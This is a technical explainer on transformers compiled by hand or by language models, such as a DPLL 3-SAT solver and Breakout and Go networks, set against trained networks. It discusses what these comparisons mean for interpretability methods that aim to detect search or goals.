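The transformer receives the formula as `-1 2 0 -1 -2 0 1 2 0 1 -2 3 0`, where a minus sign means "not" and a 0 ends each clause. It then writes `D 1 2 BackTrack -1 2 3 SAT`. `D` marks a guess. A reversed guess has no `D` because the solver must not reverse it again.

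The transformer can only add to its text, so it starts a new attempt after each conflict. It copies everything before the failed guess, then writes the opposite of that guess. For example, if `D 4 D 1 2` leads to a conflict, the next attempt begins `D 4 -1`. If a conflict occurs with no guess left to reverse, the solver writes UNSAT, meaning that no assignment satisfies the formula.

### Checking every clause at once

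The solver represents each clause as a vector with 2*p* entries, where *p* is the number of variables. The first *p* entries stand for the variables and the others for their negations. The current assignment has the same form, so with three variables, "*x*<sub>1</sub> is true" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The dot product of a clause and the assignment counts the clause's true literals. If every clause has at least one, the formula is true. To find conflicts, the solver uses another version of the assignment, with a 1 for every literal that is true or undecided. When only *x*<sub>1</sub> has a value, this is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1). Its dot product with a clause counts the clause's literals that are not false. A count of 0 is a conflict. If the count is 1 and the remaining literal is undecided, the solver must make it true.

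| Clause | Vector | Live literals when *x*<sub>1</sub> is true | Live literals when *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are true | True literals at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬*x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>2</sub> | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ¬*x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*x*<sub>2</sub> | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>2</sub> | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*x*<sub>2</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>3</sub> | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

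Attention scores are also dot products, so one head can test all the clauses in a single pass. Each clause's score is the negative of its count, so the clause with the lowest count gets the most attention of any clause. The start token has a fixed score that serves as a threshold. In the conflict test, the threshold is −½. A clause with no live literals scores 0, which is above the threshold, so the head reads a 1 from that clause. If every clause has at least one live literal, the start token has the highest score and the head reads a 0. The test for a true formula works the same way, but it counts true literals and the two outputs are reversed.

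For deduction, the threshold is −1½. When *x*<sub>1</sub> is true, clauses 1 and 2 both score −1 and the others score less than the threshold. The head averages the vectors of those two clauses and multiplies the result by the number of clauses, which gives *z* = (0, 2, 0, 4, 2, 0). An MLP then computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1),$$

where *a* = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) marks both literals of every variable that already has a value. The result is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0), which stands for *x*<sub>2</sub> and ¬*x*<sub>2</sub>, the two contradictory demands from step 2 above.

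### From attention to the next token

Suppose the network has read the formula and written `D 1`. To choose the next token, its first three layers locate the ends of clauses, the start of the current attempt and the latest guess. The fourth layer averages the literals since the last separator and multiplies the average by the number of tokens. This produces each clause's vector at the 0 that ends the clause, and the assignment's vector at the newest token. The fifth layer runs the three tests, and the last two layers combine the results with information about earlier guesses.

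The output layer then applies the first rule that fits:

1. If the formula is true, write SAT.
2. If there is a conflict and this attempt contains no guess, write UNSAT.
3. If there is any other conflict, write BackTrack.
4. If copying has reached the failed guess, write its opposite.
5. If there is more to copy from the last attempt, copy the next token.
6. If a clause requires a literal, write that literal.
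7. If the last token is not D, write D.
8. Otherwise, write a literal whose variable has no value yet.

After `D 1`, rule 6 applies and the network writes 2 or −2. Either choice leaves one clause without a live literal, so rule 3 applies next. The implementation of rule 8 favors literals that appear in many of the clauses not yet true. In the example, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and their negations each appear twice, so they tie for the first guess.

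The code in the paper's appendix is a better guide for rebuilding the solver than the printed equation for the output scores. That equation ranks BackTrack above UNSAT, so a network built from it would never output UNSAT, even for a formula with no solution.

### The theorem and the tests

Pan and colleagues prove that for any number of variables *p* and clauses *c*, some transformer of this kind decides every 3-SAT formula up to that size. It has 7 layers regardless of the number of variables, with 5 attention heads per layer and on the order of *p*² parameters, and writes at most *p* · 2<sup>*p*+1</sup> tokens. The proof shows that these tokens always correspond to a valid run of DPLL.

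They then compiled a network for up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, and tested it on 51 datasets of 2,000 formulas each. There is one dataset for each combination of a number of variables, from 4 to 20, and one of three ways of generating formulas. All the formulas have between 4.1 and 4.4 clauses per variable. Random formulas are usually solvable well below this range and unsolvable well above it, so a network tested on a wider range could score well just by counting clauses. One set of formulas consists of pairs that differ in a single literal, only one of which has a solution.

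The compiled network answered every formula correctly. On formulas with *p* variables, it used at most 8*p* · 2<sup>0.08*p*</sup> tokens. For 20 variables this is about 485 tokens, while the theorem allows almost 42 million. Deduction evidently eliminates most of the guesses on random formulas, but formulas designed to be difficult could take much longer.

### PARAT, a compiler for vectors

Pan and colleagues first tried to write the solver for Tracr, but found this so inconvenient that they made their own compiler, PARAT. PARAT programs look like ordinary Python code that uses the numerical library NumPy. As in Tracr, they contain no loops or branches that depend on a variable's value.

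Unlike a Tracr variable, a PARAT variable can be a vector of any length, which suits the solver's clauses and assignments. PARAT, but not Tracr, also lets an attention head use several variables together as its keys or queries.

Positions are the other main difference. The solver constantly calculates with them, for instance to find the next token to copy. A formula with 20 variables and its solution can take up about 800 tokens, so a Tracr lookup table for two positions would need 640,000 rows. PARAT stores a position as one number. Its MLPs can multiply two numbers exactly, because each hidden unit multiplies one input by the ReLU of another:

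$$x\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y)-x\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)=xy.$$

However, PARAT makes some intermediate values harder to find. It merges linear operations into the weights of the component that uses them, instead of storing their results in the residual stream. For example, the program explicitly computes the vector of literals that are not false, but the compiled network contains it only as part of an attention head's query. A researcher who looked for this vector in the residual stream could conclude that the solver doesn't represent it.

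### Why the weights work only up to a certain size

The vectors have room for a fixed number of variables, so a network compiled for 20 variables cannot represent more than 20. Another limit is that softmax attention never gives a position exactly zero weight, which introduces error. PARAT reduces this error by multiplying all attention scores by a constant β, as Tracr does with its factor of 100.

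In the test for a true formula, the start token scores −½ and a clause with exactly one true literal scores −1. With β = 20, the difference of ½ becomes 10, so the start token gets about 22,000 (*e*<sup>10</sup>) times as much weight as that clause. With 88 such clauses, the error is negligible. But 22,000 such clauses would together get as much weight as the start token, and the head would output ½ instead of 1. A larger β would correct this, but no single value works for formulas of every size.

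Pan and colleagues varied β on the paired formulas. Accuracy was perfect from β = 17.5 upwards. Below that it fell, and it fell more for formulas with more variables.

### Training networks on the same steps

Pan and colleagues also trained transformers with 70 million and 160 million parameters to write solutions in this format. Each training set had 500,000 formulas with worked solutions from an ordinary solver. The formulas had 6 to 10 variables in some sets and 11 to 15 in the others.

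Within the trained range, the networks were at least 99.1% accurate at deciding whether a formula had a solution, even on formulas generated differently from the training data. Between 86% and 99% of their solutions were valid from start to finish. There are more than 10<sup>56</sup> formulas with just six variables, so the networks could not have memorized the answers and had very likely learned some procedure that works across formulas of that size.

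Accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training, although the training data had included the tokens for all 20 variables. Pan and colleagues see this as consistent with their theorem, in which the network's size depends on the number of variables. That does not seem to explain the failure, because a single compiled network with seven layers solved every formula from 4 to 20 variables. Weights that solve the larger problems therefore exist, but training on smaller problems did not find a procedure that generalized.

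### Do trained networks check the current state?

Whether to backtrack should depend only on the formula and the current assignment, not on how the solver reached that assignment. The compiled solver's conflict test has this property because it reads only the clauses and the tokens since the last separator. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trained networks have it too.

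The transformers had about 6 million parameters and were trained on 5,000 recorded searches. The main test used only solvable 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables. Separate software made the deductions and exposed conflicts, so the network only had to make guesses and decide when to backtrack.

An ordinary transformer solved 16.5% of the formulas when it could read the whole search so far, but 4.8% when it received only the formula and the current state. Another transformer had the same training data but an attention mask that prevented it from reading earlier steps, and it solved 93.4% from the current state. Phua and colleagues also compared 28,420 pairs of situations with the same state but different histories. The ordinary network chose the same action for both situations in 71% of pairs. The masked network did so in every pair, which the mask guarantees.

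The ordinary architecture did better when Phua and colleagues trained it on 100,000 individual states instead of whole searches, solving 93.0%. The recorded searches had let it rely on patterns in the history that happened to accompany the right decision. A trained network can therefore write out a backtracking search while basing its decisions partly on something other than the current state.

Phua and colleagues found a separate problem when the information needed for a decision was scattered through the text. In a tree-traversal task, the network had to recall every branch it had already visited, and its accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of branches. If each recall were 99% reliable, 64 recalls would all succeed about 53% of the time. Listing the visited branches again at each step solved this problem. The copying in the compiled solver has a similar benefit, because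 it keeps the whole current assignment together after the latest BackTrack.

These results concern conflicts that the software had already exposed. The networks did not learn to recognize dead ends earlier, and without the software they solved almost nothing.

### The exponential limit is not a limit on 3-SAT

The exponential bound on the number of steps comes from Pan and colleagues' construction, which makes at most 2<sup>*p*</sup> attempts of about 2*p* tokens each. They attribute the exponential number of steps to the difficulty of 3-SAT, but another algorithm could need fewer.

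Until recently, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the worst-case running time of every 3-SAT algorithm grows at least as fast as 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for *n* variables and some constant *c* above zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that also counts the solutions, and whose running time eventually falls below 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for every such *c*. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input.

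The refutation makes no practical difference to a solver for 20 variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat CDCL, the practical successor to DPLL. CDCL learns a new clause from each conflict and can jump back past several guesses at once.

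The new algorithms still take more than polynomial time, where polynomial time is time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). If P and NP differ, no efficient compiler can produce 3-SAT solvers that always finish in a polynomial number of tokens, because compiling and running one would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

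### What could be swapped

The formula is part of the input, so the user can change it without changing any weights. The aim of making the formula true is in the weights, spread across several components. One head determines when to stop, and another determines when to abandon an attempt. Deduction leads the solver towards assignments that avoid conflicts, and the rule for guessing favours literals that appear in many unresolved clauses. The order of the output rules combines these parts.

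Exchanging the roles of "formula true" and "conflict" in the first three output rules is not enough to make the solver search correctly for an assignment that makes the formula false. The solver would stop at a conflict and backtrack whenever the formula became true, but the deduction head would still set variables to satisfy clauses. For the formula *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>2</sub>, the solver might guess that *x*<sub>1</sub> is true, which makes the formula true, and then backtrack. With *x*<sub>1</sub> false, the deduction head would make *x*<sub>2</sub> true. The formula would be true again with no guess left to reverse, so the solver would report that nothing makes it false, even though setting both variables to false does. As with the planner specialized for cell 3, comparing the weights would not reveal the problem.

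A better candidate for a swappable goal is one that can be added to the search for a solution. Suppose that making a variable true has a cost, and the solver should find the cheapest assignment that makes the formula true. A fixed vector could hold the costs, and its dot product with the assignment would give the cost so far. Conflict detection and deduction could stay as they are, because even the cheapest assignment has to make every clause true. Pan and colleagues did not build this version, but it would need three changes to the rules:

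- When the formula is true, the solver records the assignment and its cost, then backtracks instead of stopping.
- It also backtracks when the cost so far is at least as high as that of the last recorded assignment.
- When no guess is left to reverse, it outputs the last recorded assignment, or UNSAT if there is none.

For *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>2</sub> with costs of 5 and 2, this solver might first record *x*<sub>1</sub> at a cost of 5. It would then reverse that guess, deduce *x*<sub>2</sub>, record it at a cost of 2 and return it as the answer. Changing only the two numbers in the cost vector, to 1 and 4, would make the solver record *x*<sub>1</sub> at a cost of 1, abandon *x*<sub>2</sub> because its cost is higher, and return *x*<sub>1</sub>.

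## How compiled weights differ from trained weights

Compiled planners are much tidier internally than trained networks, and most of that tidiness is unrelated to search. A search detector might therefore work on a compiled planner only because the network is tidy, then fail on a trained one.

### Seven differences

Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions. In design A, the planner that lists all eight plans, a researcher can overwrite a plan's score without changing its end cell. In a trained network, the directions for the two might overlap. If their dot product were 0.3, adding 1 to the score would also add 0.3 to the reading for the end cell. Separate dimensions therefore make interventions such as activation patching cleaner, and they keep other variables from affecting a probe's reading.

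Writing weights without training does not guarantee that facts stay separate. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write science facts into sparse tables and into a transformer. Removing a fact from a table changed an average of 0.5 to 1.8 answers out of 3,530. In the transformer, the effects of edits did not reliably stay local, and the network answered fewer questions correctly than a keyword search over the same facts. The likely cause is interference between overlapping representations.

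By default, Tracr stores variables in a one-hot code (one dimension per value), so a probe for "the score is 1" only has to read one number. One-hot codes also suit sparse autoencoders, which are designed to describe a network's internal state as a few active features from a long list, because a compiled network's state already has that form. A trained planner might store a distance as a single number or spread it over many dimensions, and a detector designed to find one unit per distance would miss it.

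Most of a compiled network's weights are zero. In design A, an investigator can start at the dimensions for the score and follow the few non-zero weights back to the end cell. This sparsity helps methods that trace circuits or read the weights directly. In an ordinary trained network, almost every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the investigator has to decide which connections are too weak to matter.

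The weights that remain are often large enough to act as switches. Tracr's factor of 100 leaves unselected positions with almost no attention. In a trained head, two scores might differ by only 2, which gives the higher-scoring position 88% of their combined attention. Sharp attention helps methods that read attention patterns because it shows exactly where information came from. Switch-like weights are also easier to translate into rules.

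Tracr's networks have no layer normalization, so researchers can easily work out the direct effect of removing a component. This helps methods that remove components or divide up credit for the output. With normalization, removing one component can also change the others. Suppose normalization scales every vector to length 1, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Removing the 4 leaves (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0), so the first number rises from 0.6 to 1 even though only the second was removed.

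A compiled network also contains few leftover weights. Training starts from random weights and never corrects some of them. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an input unit is never active in training, more data of the same kind cannot teach the network how to treat it. The planted goal of reaching a red cell is an example. In the compiled planner, the unused row for cell −3 gives an exact score of 1. A trained planner that had never reached cell −3 might have arbitrary starting values there, and an investigator could not easily tell whether they amounted to a goal. Investigators scanning a network for anything resembling an objective therefore have less to sift through in a compiled planner.

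Finally, a Tracr program usually has only one mechanism for each function, which helps every method that tests a component by removing it. If someone gives every plan in design A the same score, the planner can no longer choose by the goal. A trained planner that scores plans might also have learned a shortcut, such as "from cell 0, go right", that gives the same answer. Making the scores equal would then change nothing at cell 0, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the scores did not matter.

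Researchers can deliberately reduce some of these differences, but a plain Tracr network has all seven.

### A Breakout network written by a language model

In November 2026, researchers could measure several of these differences on networks that a language model had written. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rules of small video games and asked it for the weights of networks that play them. For Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air and knock out bricks, Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, with no training and no way to run code.

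A team at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment over three days. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, also compared the weights of written networks with those of a network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm:

| Network | Non-zero weights | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 4% (815) | 10 | 1,000 |
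| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

Astra's network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and no connection in the network takes the bricks as input.

Goworek and colleagues then asked Opus 5.5 and a separate session of Astra to turn the weights back into Python code. Both could analyse the weights with Python but could not run the network or simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested and matched its average score of 502.9 over 1,000 games.

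The translation worked on bad networks too. Breakout networks by other models, including two that scored 14 and 1, became programs that matched them in every state tested, mistakes included. The size of the weights in the units that choose the move affected which boards the programs matched on. In Astra's network, these weights are between 200 and 1,000, and the programs matched it even on boards that could never occur in a game. In Opus 5.5's network, they are only 3 or −3, and its program was exact only on possible boards.

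Reading trained networks was much harder. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own and showed Astra the weights. It recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for instance, it inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, but the player has to hit it with a separate action. The two tests are not fully comparable, because Astra had no tools for the trained networks. Still, a method that can recover the whole program of a written network may recover little more than the board layout from a trained one.

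The Breakout network follows rules and does not search. It predicts one landing point and moves the paddle towards it, without predicting what would happen if the paddle went left, went right or stayed still. In Demski's terms, it is closer to a control process, like the guided missile. It outputs a value for each action, but a detector would be wrong to treat those values as scores for competing plans.

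Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write a network of about 1.5 million weights for Go on a 9×9 board. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) describes a network that uses hand-designed rules to choose a move without looking ahead. It tracks liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones), groups with only one liberty left, and eyes (enclosed empty points that help a group survive).

According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), a replication with Claude Opus 5.5, the reported "50 forward passes" were batches of 128 practice games that Astra could use while writing the weights. With no practice games, Astra's network won 54% to 55% of its games against each of two small PPO networks, and with 50 batches it won 81% to 84%. Against a PPO network of its own size, it won 26% to 43% without practice and 70% to 79% with it. The practice helped Astra revise the rules, but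 the finished network still had no lookahead.

### How good the written networks are

The baselines in these comparisons were probably weak. Astra's Breakout network scored 517, while the PPO network of Takehi and colleagues scored 25 after 500 million training steps. Goworek and colleagues cite a well-tuned PPO network that scored 679 on the same game, though its setup and scoring may have differed. The Go network never played an established Go program. Maier adds that the original work made no comparison with the same rules written as ordinary code, which would have been the most obvious one.

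In later experiments, language models did better when they wrote code than when they wrote network weights. Goworek and colleagues found that every model's programs outscored its networks. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested language models on 20 unpublished puzzle games. With feedback, the four strongest models solved 97% to 100% of new levels by writing Python programs, but only 33% to 56% by writing weights for a fixed network.

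Written weights did badly on a task that has no obvious program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing the images. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 96.7% for training the same architecture.

Feedback can close much of the gap. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 up to 50 attempts at a different digit network and reported the network's accuracy and most common confusions after each attempt. Three runs reached 88% to 91% accuracy. They started from hand-drawn templates but ended with classifiers built from measurements of the training images, so the final weights depended a good deal on data.

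Like Breakout, planning on a row of cells can be described completely in a few lines of code. A language model that planned a conversation would have to judge options using knowledge that nobody can write down in full. If it used search, the surrounding features might therefore be much more like those of a digit classifier than those of design A.

### Where written networks depart from the pattern

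Lehmann's experiments show that sparse weights are common beyond Breakout. When the language models could design their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. But *Spec2Weights* shows that sparsity depends on the task. A network written to check the final digit of card numbers has 21,360 non-zero parameters out of 31,298, while one that finds shortest paths has 11 out of 177.

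The shortest-path network is also a useful relative of design B, the planner that spreads distances from the goal. It can process a graph of any size, with connections between 1 and 5 units long. Instead of a distance *d*, it stores a closeness of 4,096 − *d*. The starting point has closeness 4,096 and everything else begins at 0. In each round, a node *v* compares its own closeness with what each neighbour *u* offers:

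$$c_{t+1}(v) = \max\big(c_t(v),\; \max_u\,[\,c_t(u) - w_{uv}\,]\big),$$

where *w<sub>uv</sub>* is the length of the connection. Along a path with connections of length 5, the closeness falls from 4,096 to 4,091 and then 4,086, so the distances are 0, 5 and 10.

This network represents closeness as the sum of two units and has no one-hot code for distance, so a probe that read only one unit could get the wrong value. The network computes distances but does not choose a route, so it is a component of a planner and does not search by itself.

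The network's weights are simple enough that Bhattacharjee and colleagues could prove where it works. Its answer is exact for every distance up to 4,096. On a path whose connections each have length 5, it is correct for 819 steps, a distance of 4,095, and fails at step 820 because closeness cannot go below 0. The team proved that 12 of their 15 written networks are exact on every input in a stated range, and each proof took about a minute or less.

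The standard 32-bit number format can represent every whole number up to 2<sup>24</sup>, about 16.8 million. If a layer uses only integers or simple binary fractions and its sums stay within that limit, it makes no rounding errors, regardless of the order of addition. This helps methods that try to prove facts about a network, which would have much more trouble with the irregular decimals that training produces.

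Written weights are more fragile than trained ones, but this difference does not help detect search. In Lehmann's fixed network, random noise the size of PPO's first training update removed most of the written weights' success, and so did the update itself. Lehmann then asked three language models for weights that could withstand noise. Two produced weights that tolerated about 10,000 times more, but PPO's first update to these weights was 10 to 100 times larger than before and still removed most of their success. Switching to a slightly less precise number format changed the decisions of 11 of the 60 written networks tested. A method that examines how a network responds to noise or further training might therefore distinguish written networks from trained ones regardless of whether either searches.

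### The same algorithm, compiled and learned

A Breakout network trained by PPO may follow a different strategy from Astra's, so differences in their weights could reflect the strategy as well as how the weights were produced. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) made a closer comparison in *Mind The Gap* by compiling graph algorithms and training networks on the same algorithms. They used graph neural networks, in which each node has a vector and exchanges information with its neighbours.

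The study covered three algorithms. Breadth-first search explores outward from a starting node, one ring of neighbours at a time. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, then backs up to try another. Like design B, Bellman–Ford repeatedly updates every node's distance using its neighbours' distances, but it allows connections of different lengths.

The compiled Bellman–Ford network stores four numbers at each node: its distance, whether the algorithm has reached it, the previous node on its route, and its own label. Attention picks the neighbour that offers the shortest total distance. The smallest version has about 500 parameters.

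Trained networks had average accuracies as follows on a test of whether they generalized to larger graphs:

| Algorithm | Trained on every step | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between how accurate a network was and how closely it followed the algorithm in the table. They also found that the output layers did a surprising amount of the computation. For breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, the learned attention patterns were only slightly similar to the correct ones at the start, and then diverged. Networks trained on the intermediate steps predicted the early steps well and the later ones badly.

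A detector tuned on the compiled version to find a running distance at every node might find nothing in a trained network that answers nine out of ten questions correctly. Researchers couldn't tell whether the detector had missed something.

The poor results for depth-first search matter for planners because the compiled 3-SAT solver also follows one line of guesses and backtracks. The trained networks got about 99% on depth-first search for graphs of the sizes they had trained on, but this accuracy did not carry over to larger graphs. Longer training examples were not the cause. When Saldyt and Kambhampati lengthened the breadth-first examples by visiting one neighbour at a time, accuracy was still 92.9%. When they simplified the depth-first examples, accuracy was still only 11.7%.

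Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest, as a preliminary hypothesis, that training is best at finding algorithms that can do many steps in parallel. If this holds for planning, a trained network would be more likely to spread values across many states at once, as design B does, than to backtrack within a single pass. This prediction doesn't cover transformers that write out their steps.

### Trained networks that resemble programs

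Some trained networks are much closer to compiled ones. Huang and colleagues translated small trained transformers back into a dialect of RASP and counted a translation as successful if its output matched the network's on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

Among networks that handled longer inputs, translation worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed for all three algorithmic tasks and all three languages where the networks did not handle longer inputs.

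A large network can contain a tiny program. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and a four-layer transformer to find the most frequent character in a string. The full program for the one-layer model had 56 lines, and the one for the four-layer model had 16,201,616. Once the parts that didn't affect the output were removed, each program had three lines.

The recovered programs do not always match what a programmer would write for Tracr. Tracr's sorting program ranks all the numbers at once, but the trained sorter works through the list one token at a time. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it first outputs 4 and then finds the next larger number. After it outputs 9, its attention head gives the most weight to 10 and less to 15, and an MLP selects the number with the most weight. When no larger number remains, the attention spreads out and the MLP ends the list.

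This head does something close to the "select-best" operation that RASP lacks. A trained planner could pick the highest-scoring plan the same way, without computing a rank. A detector that learned from design A to look for ranks would miss this method.

The failures are harder to interpret. On one language of nested brackets, the network generalized well, but the method failed because it could not replace the network's layer normalization with a fixed linear operation. This failure may be due more to the method than to the network. In networks that did not generalize, pruning usually achieved little even with layer normalization left in place. Huang and colleagues think these networks rely on entangled mechanisms that do not correspond to any short program. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, though parts of one might.

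Developers can also train transformers to have mostly zero weights, although ordinary training does not produce them. In 2025, OpenAI trained transformers in which only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit could connect to only a few others. The circuits responsible for particular behaviours were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary transformers. At a given network size, sparser networks were easier to understand but less capable, and increasing the total number of parameters improved this trade-off.

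A trained network's plan can be readable but have an unfamiliar layout. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network marks its planned moves on an internal map of the board, where a strong activation at a square means that a box there will go in a certain direction. It extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which allows another path to replace it. A detector built around design A would look for finished plans side by side, so to work on the Sokoban network it would have to recognize pieces of routes that are still growing.

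## Making a compiled planner resemble a trained network

Researchers can make a compiled planner less tidy before testing a search detector on it, but most ways of doing so make it less certain that the network still runs the compiled program. Changing the coordinates is an exception because it leaves the computation intact. Compression changes how the network stores its variables, and training can change what it computes.

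### Rotation and other exact changes

Tracr gives every variable its own axes in the residual stream. In design A, the planner that lists all eight plans, two of the numbers at each plan's position are *s*, which is 1 if the plan reaches the goal, and *t*, which is 1 if the agent starts at cell 2. A programmer can rotate these two axes by 45 degrees, so that the network stores

$$a = \frac{s-t}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{s+t}{\sqrt2}.$$

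With the goal at cell 3, the numbers change like this:

| Start cell | Plan | *s* | *t* | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | LLL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | RRR | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | LLL | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | LRR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Neither new axis determines the score on its own. A value of 0 for *a*, or 0.71 for *b*, can occur in either a successful plan or a failed one. But the score *s* is still (*a* + *b*)/√2. The key lookup used to read the score with a weight of 1 on its axis. It now gets exactly the same number with weights of 1/√2 on both *a* and *b*.

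This works for the whole residual stream. If *R* is a rotation matrix, every component writes *Rv* instead of *v* and reads with the weights *Rw* instead of *w*, and

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rv) = w\cdot v.$$

A random rotation spreads each variable over nearly all the dimensions and fills in most of the zeros in the weights that connect to the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues suggest it as a simple way to make a compiled network harder to read. The method relies on Tracr's lack of layer normalization, because the common kind, which subtracts the mean of all dimensions, would give different results after a rotation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) also notes that reading from the residual stream is exactly linear only in networks without normalization.

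Inside an MLP, the programmer can reorder and rescale the hidden units without changing the output. For example, a ReLU unit's inputs can be multiplied by 5 and its outgoing weights divided by 5, because ReLU(5*x*) = 5 ReLU(*x*). The programmer cannot rotate the hidden units, because ReLU acts on each one separately. An investigator could therefore still notice that only one of the 24 units in design A's end-cell table is active at each plan's position, which is typical of a lookup table.

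After these changes, the programmer still knows the mechanism exactly, apart from rounding errors, and can undo the rotation. The changes defeat only detectors that depend on individual axes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compares several ways of matching an algorithm's variables to a network's internal state. The simplest, which it calls the identity map, assumes that the existing axes are meaningful, so it would fail on a rotated planner. A method that can first apply a linear transformation would succeed, and a linear probe would work as well as before.

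The goal can still be swapped if both networks have the same rotation and the same order of units. In the original planner, moving the goal from cell 3 to cell −1 changes four numbers. After a rotation, the move still changes only the outgoing weights of two hidden units, but it affects nearly every dimension they write to.

### Squeezing variables into fewer dimensions

Rotation does not produce superposition, because the residual stream keeps the same number of dimensions. Lindner and colleagues went further by using a matrix *W* to squeeze a compiled network's *D* dimensions into a smaller number *d*. Every component writes through *W* and reads through its transpose. They froze all the other weights and trained only *W*, to minimize

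$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x),\hat f_W(x)\big)+\sum_i \big(h_i(x)-\hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term compares the final outputs of the compiled and compressed networks. The second compares the output of each layer, which encourages the compressed network to follow the same steps as the compiled one. Each run took one to four hours on two processor cores.

When one component writes *x* and another reads it, the reader receives *xWWᵀ*. With fewer dimensions than before, *WWᵀ* cannot be the identity matrix, so some variables must interfere, but this need not cause errors. Design A's three start cells normally take up three dimensions, but they fit into two if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When the agent starts at cell 2, the readings for cells 0, 1 and 2 are then −½, −½ and 1. The end-cell lookup adds the readings for a start cell and a position, subtracts 1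 and applies ReLU. The wrong start cells still come out as 0, so the lookup remains exact.

For `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", Lindner and colleagues reduced the residual stream from 14 dimensions to about 6 without hurting performance. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the answer mostly had their own dimensions, and *W* had discarded the tokens a, b and c, which the program does not need to tell apart. The position codes overlapped, as did "the token is x" and `is_x`, which carry almost the same information.

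Compression was less faithful for the sorting program `sort_unique`. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The difference came from `target_pos`, the position each number should move to. The original stores it as a one-hot code, while the compressed network seems to use a single number.

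The compiler's labels are therefore no longer an exact ground truth. For example, the labels list a separate dimension for place 2, but the network stores place 2 as the value 2 on a scale. A detector that correctly identified the scale would be marked wrong if it were scored against the labels. Researchers now have to measure how each variable has changed, which they can do because they still know *W* and all the frozen weights.

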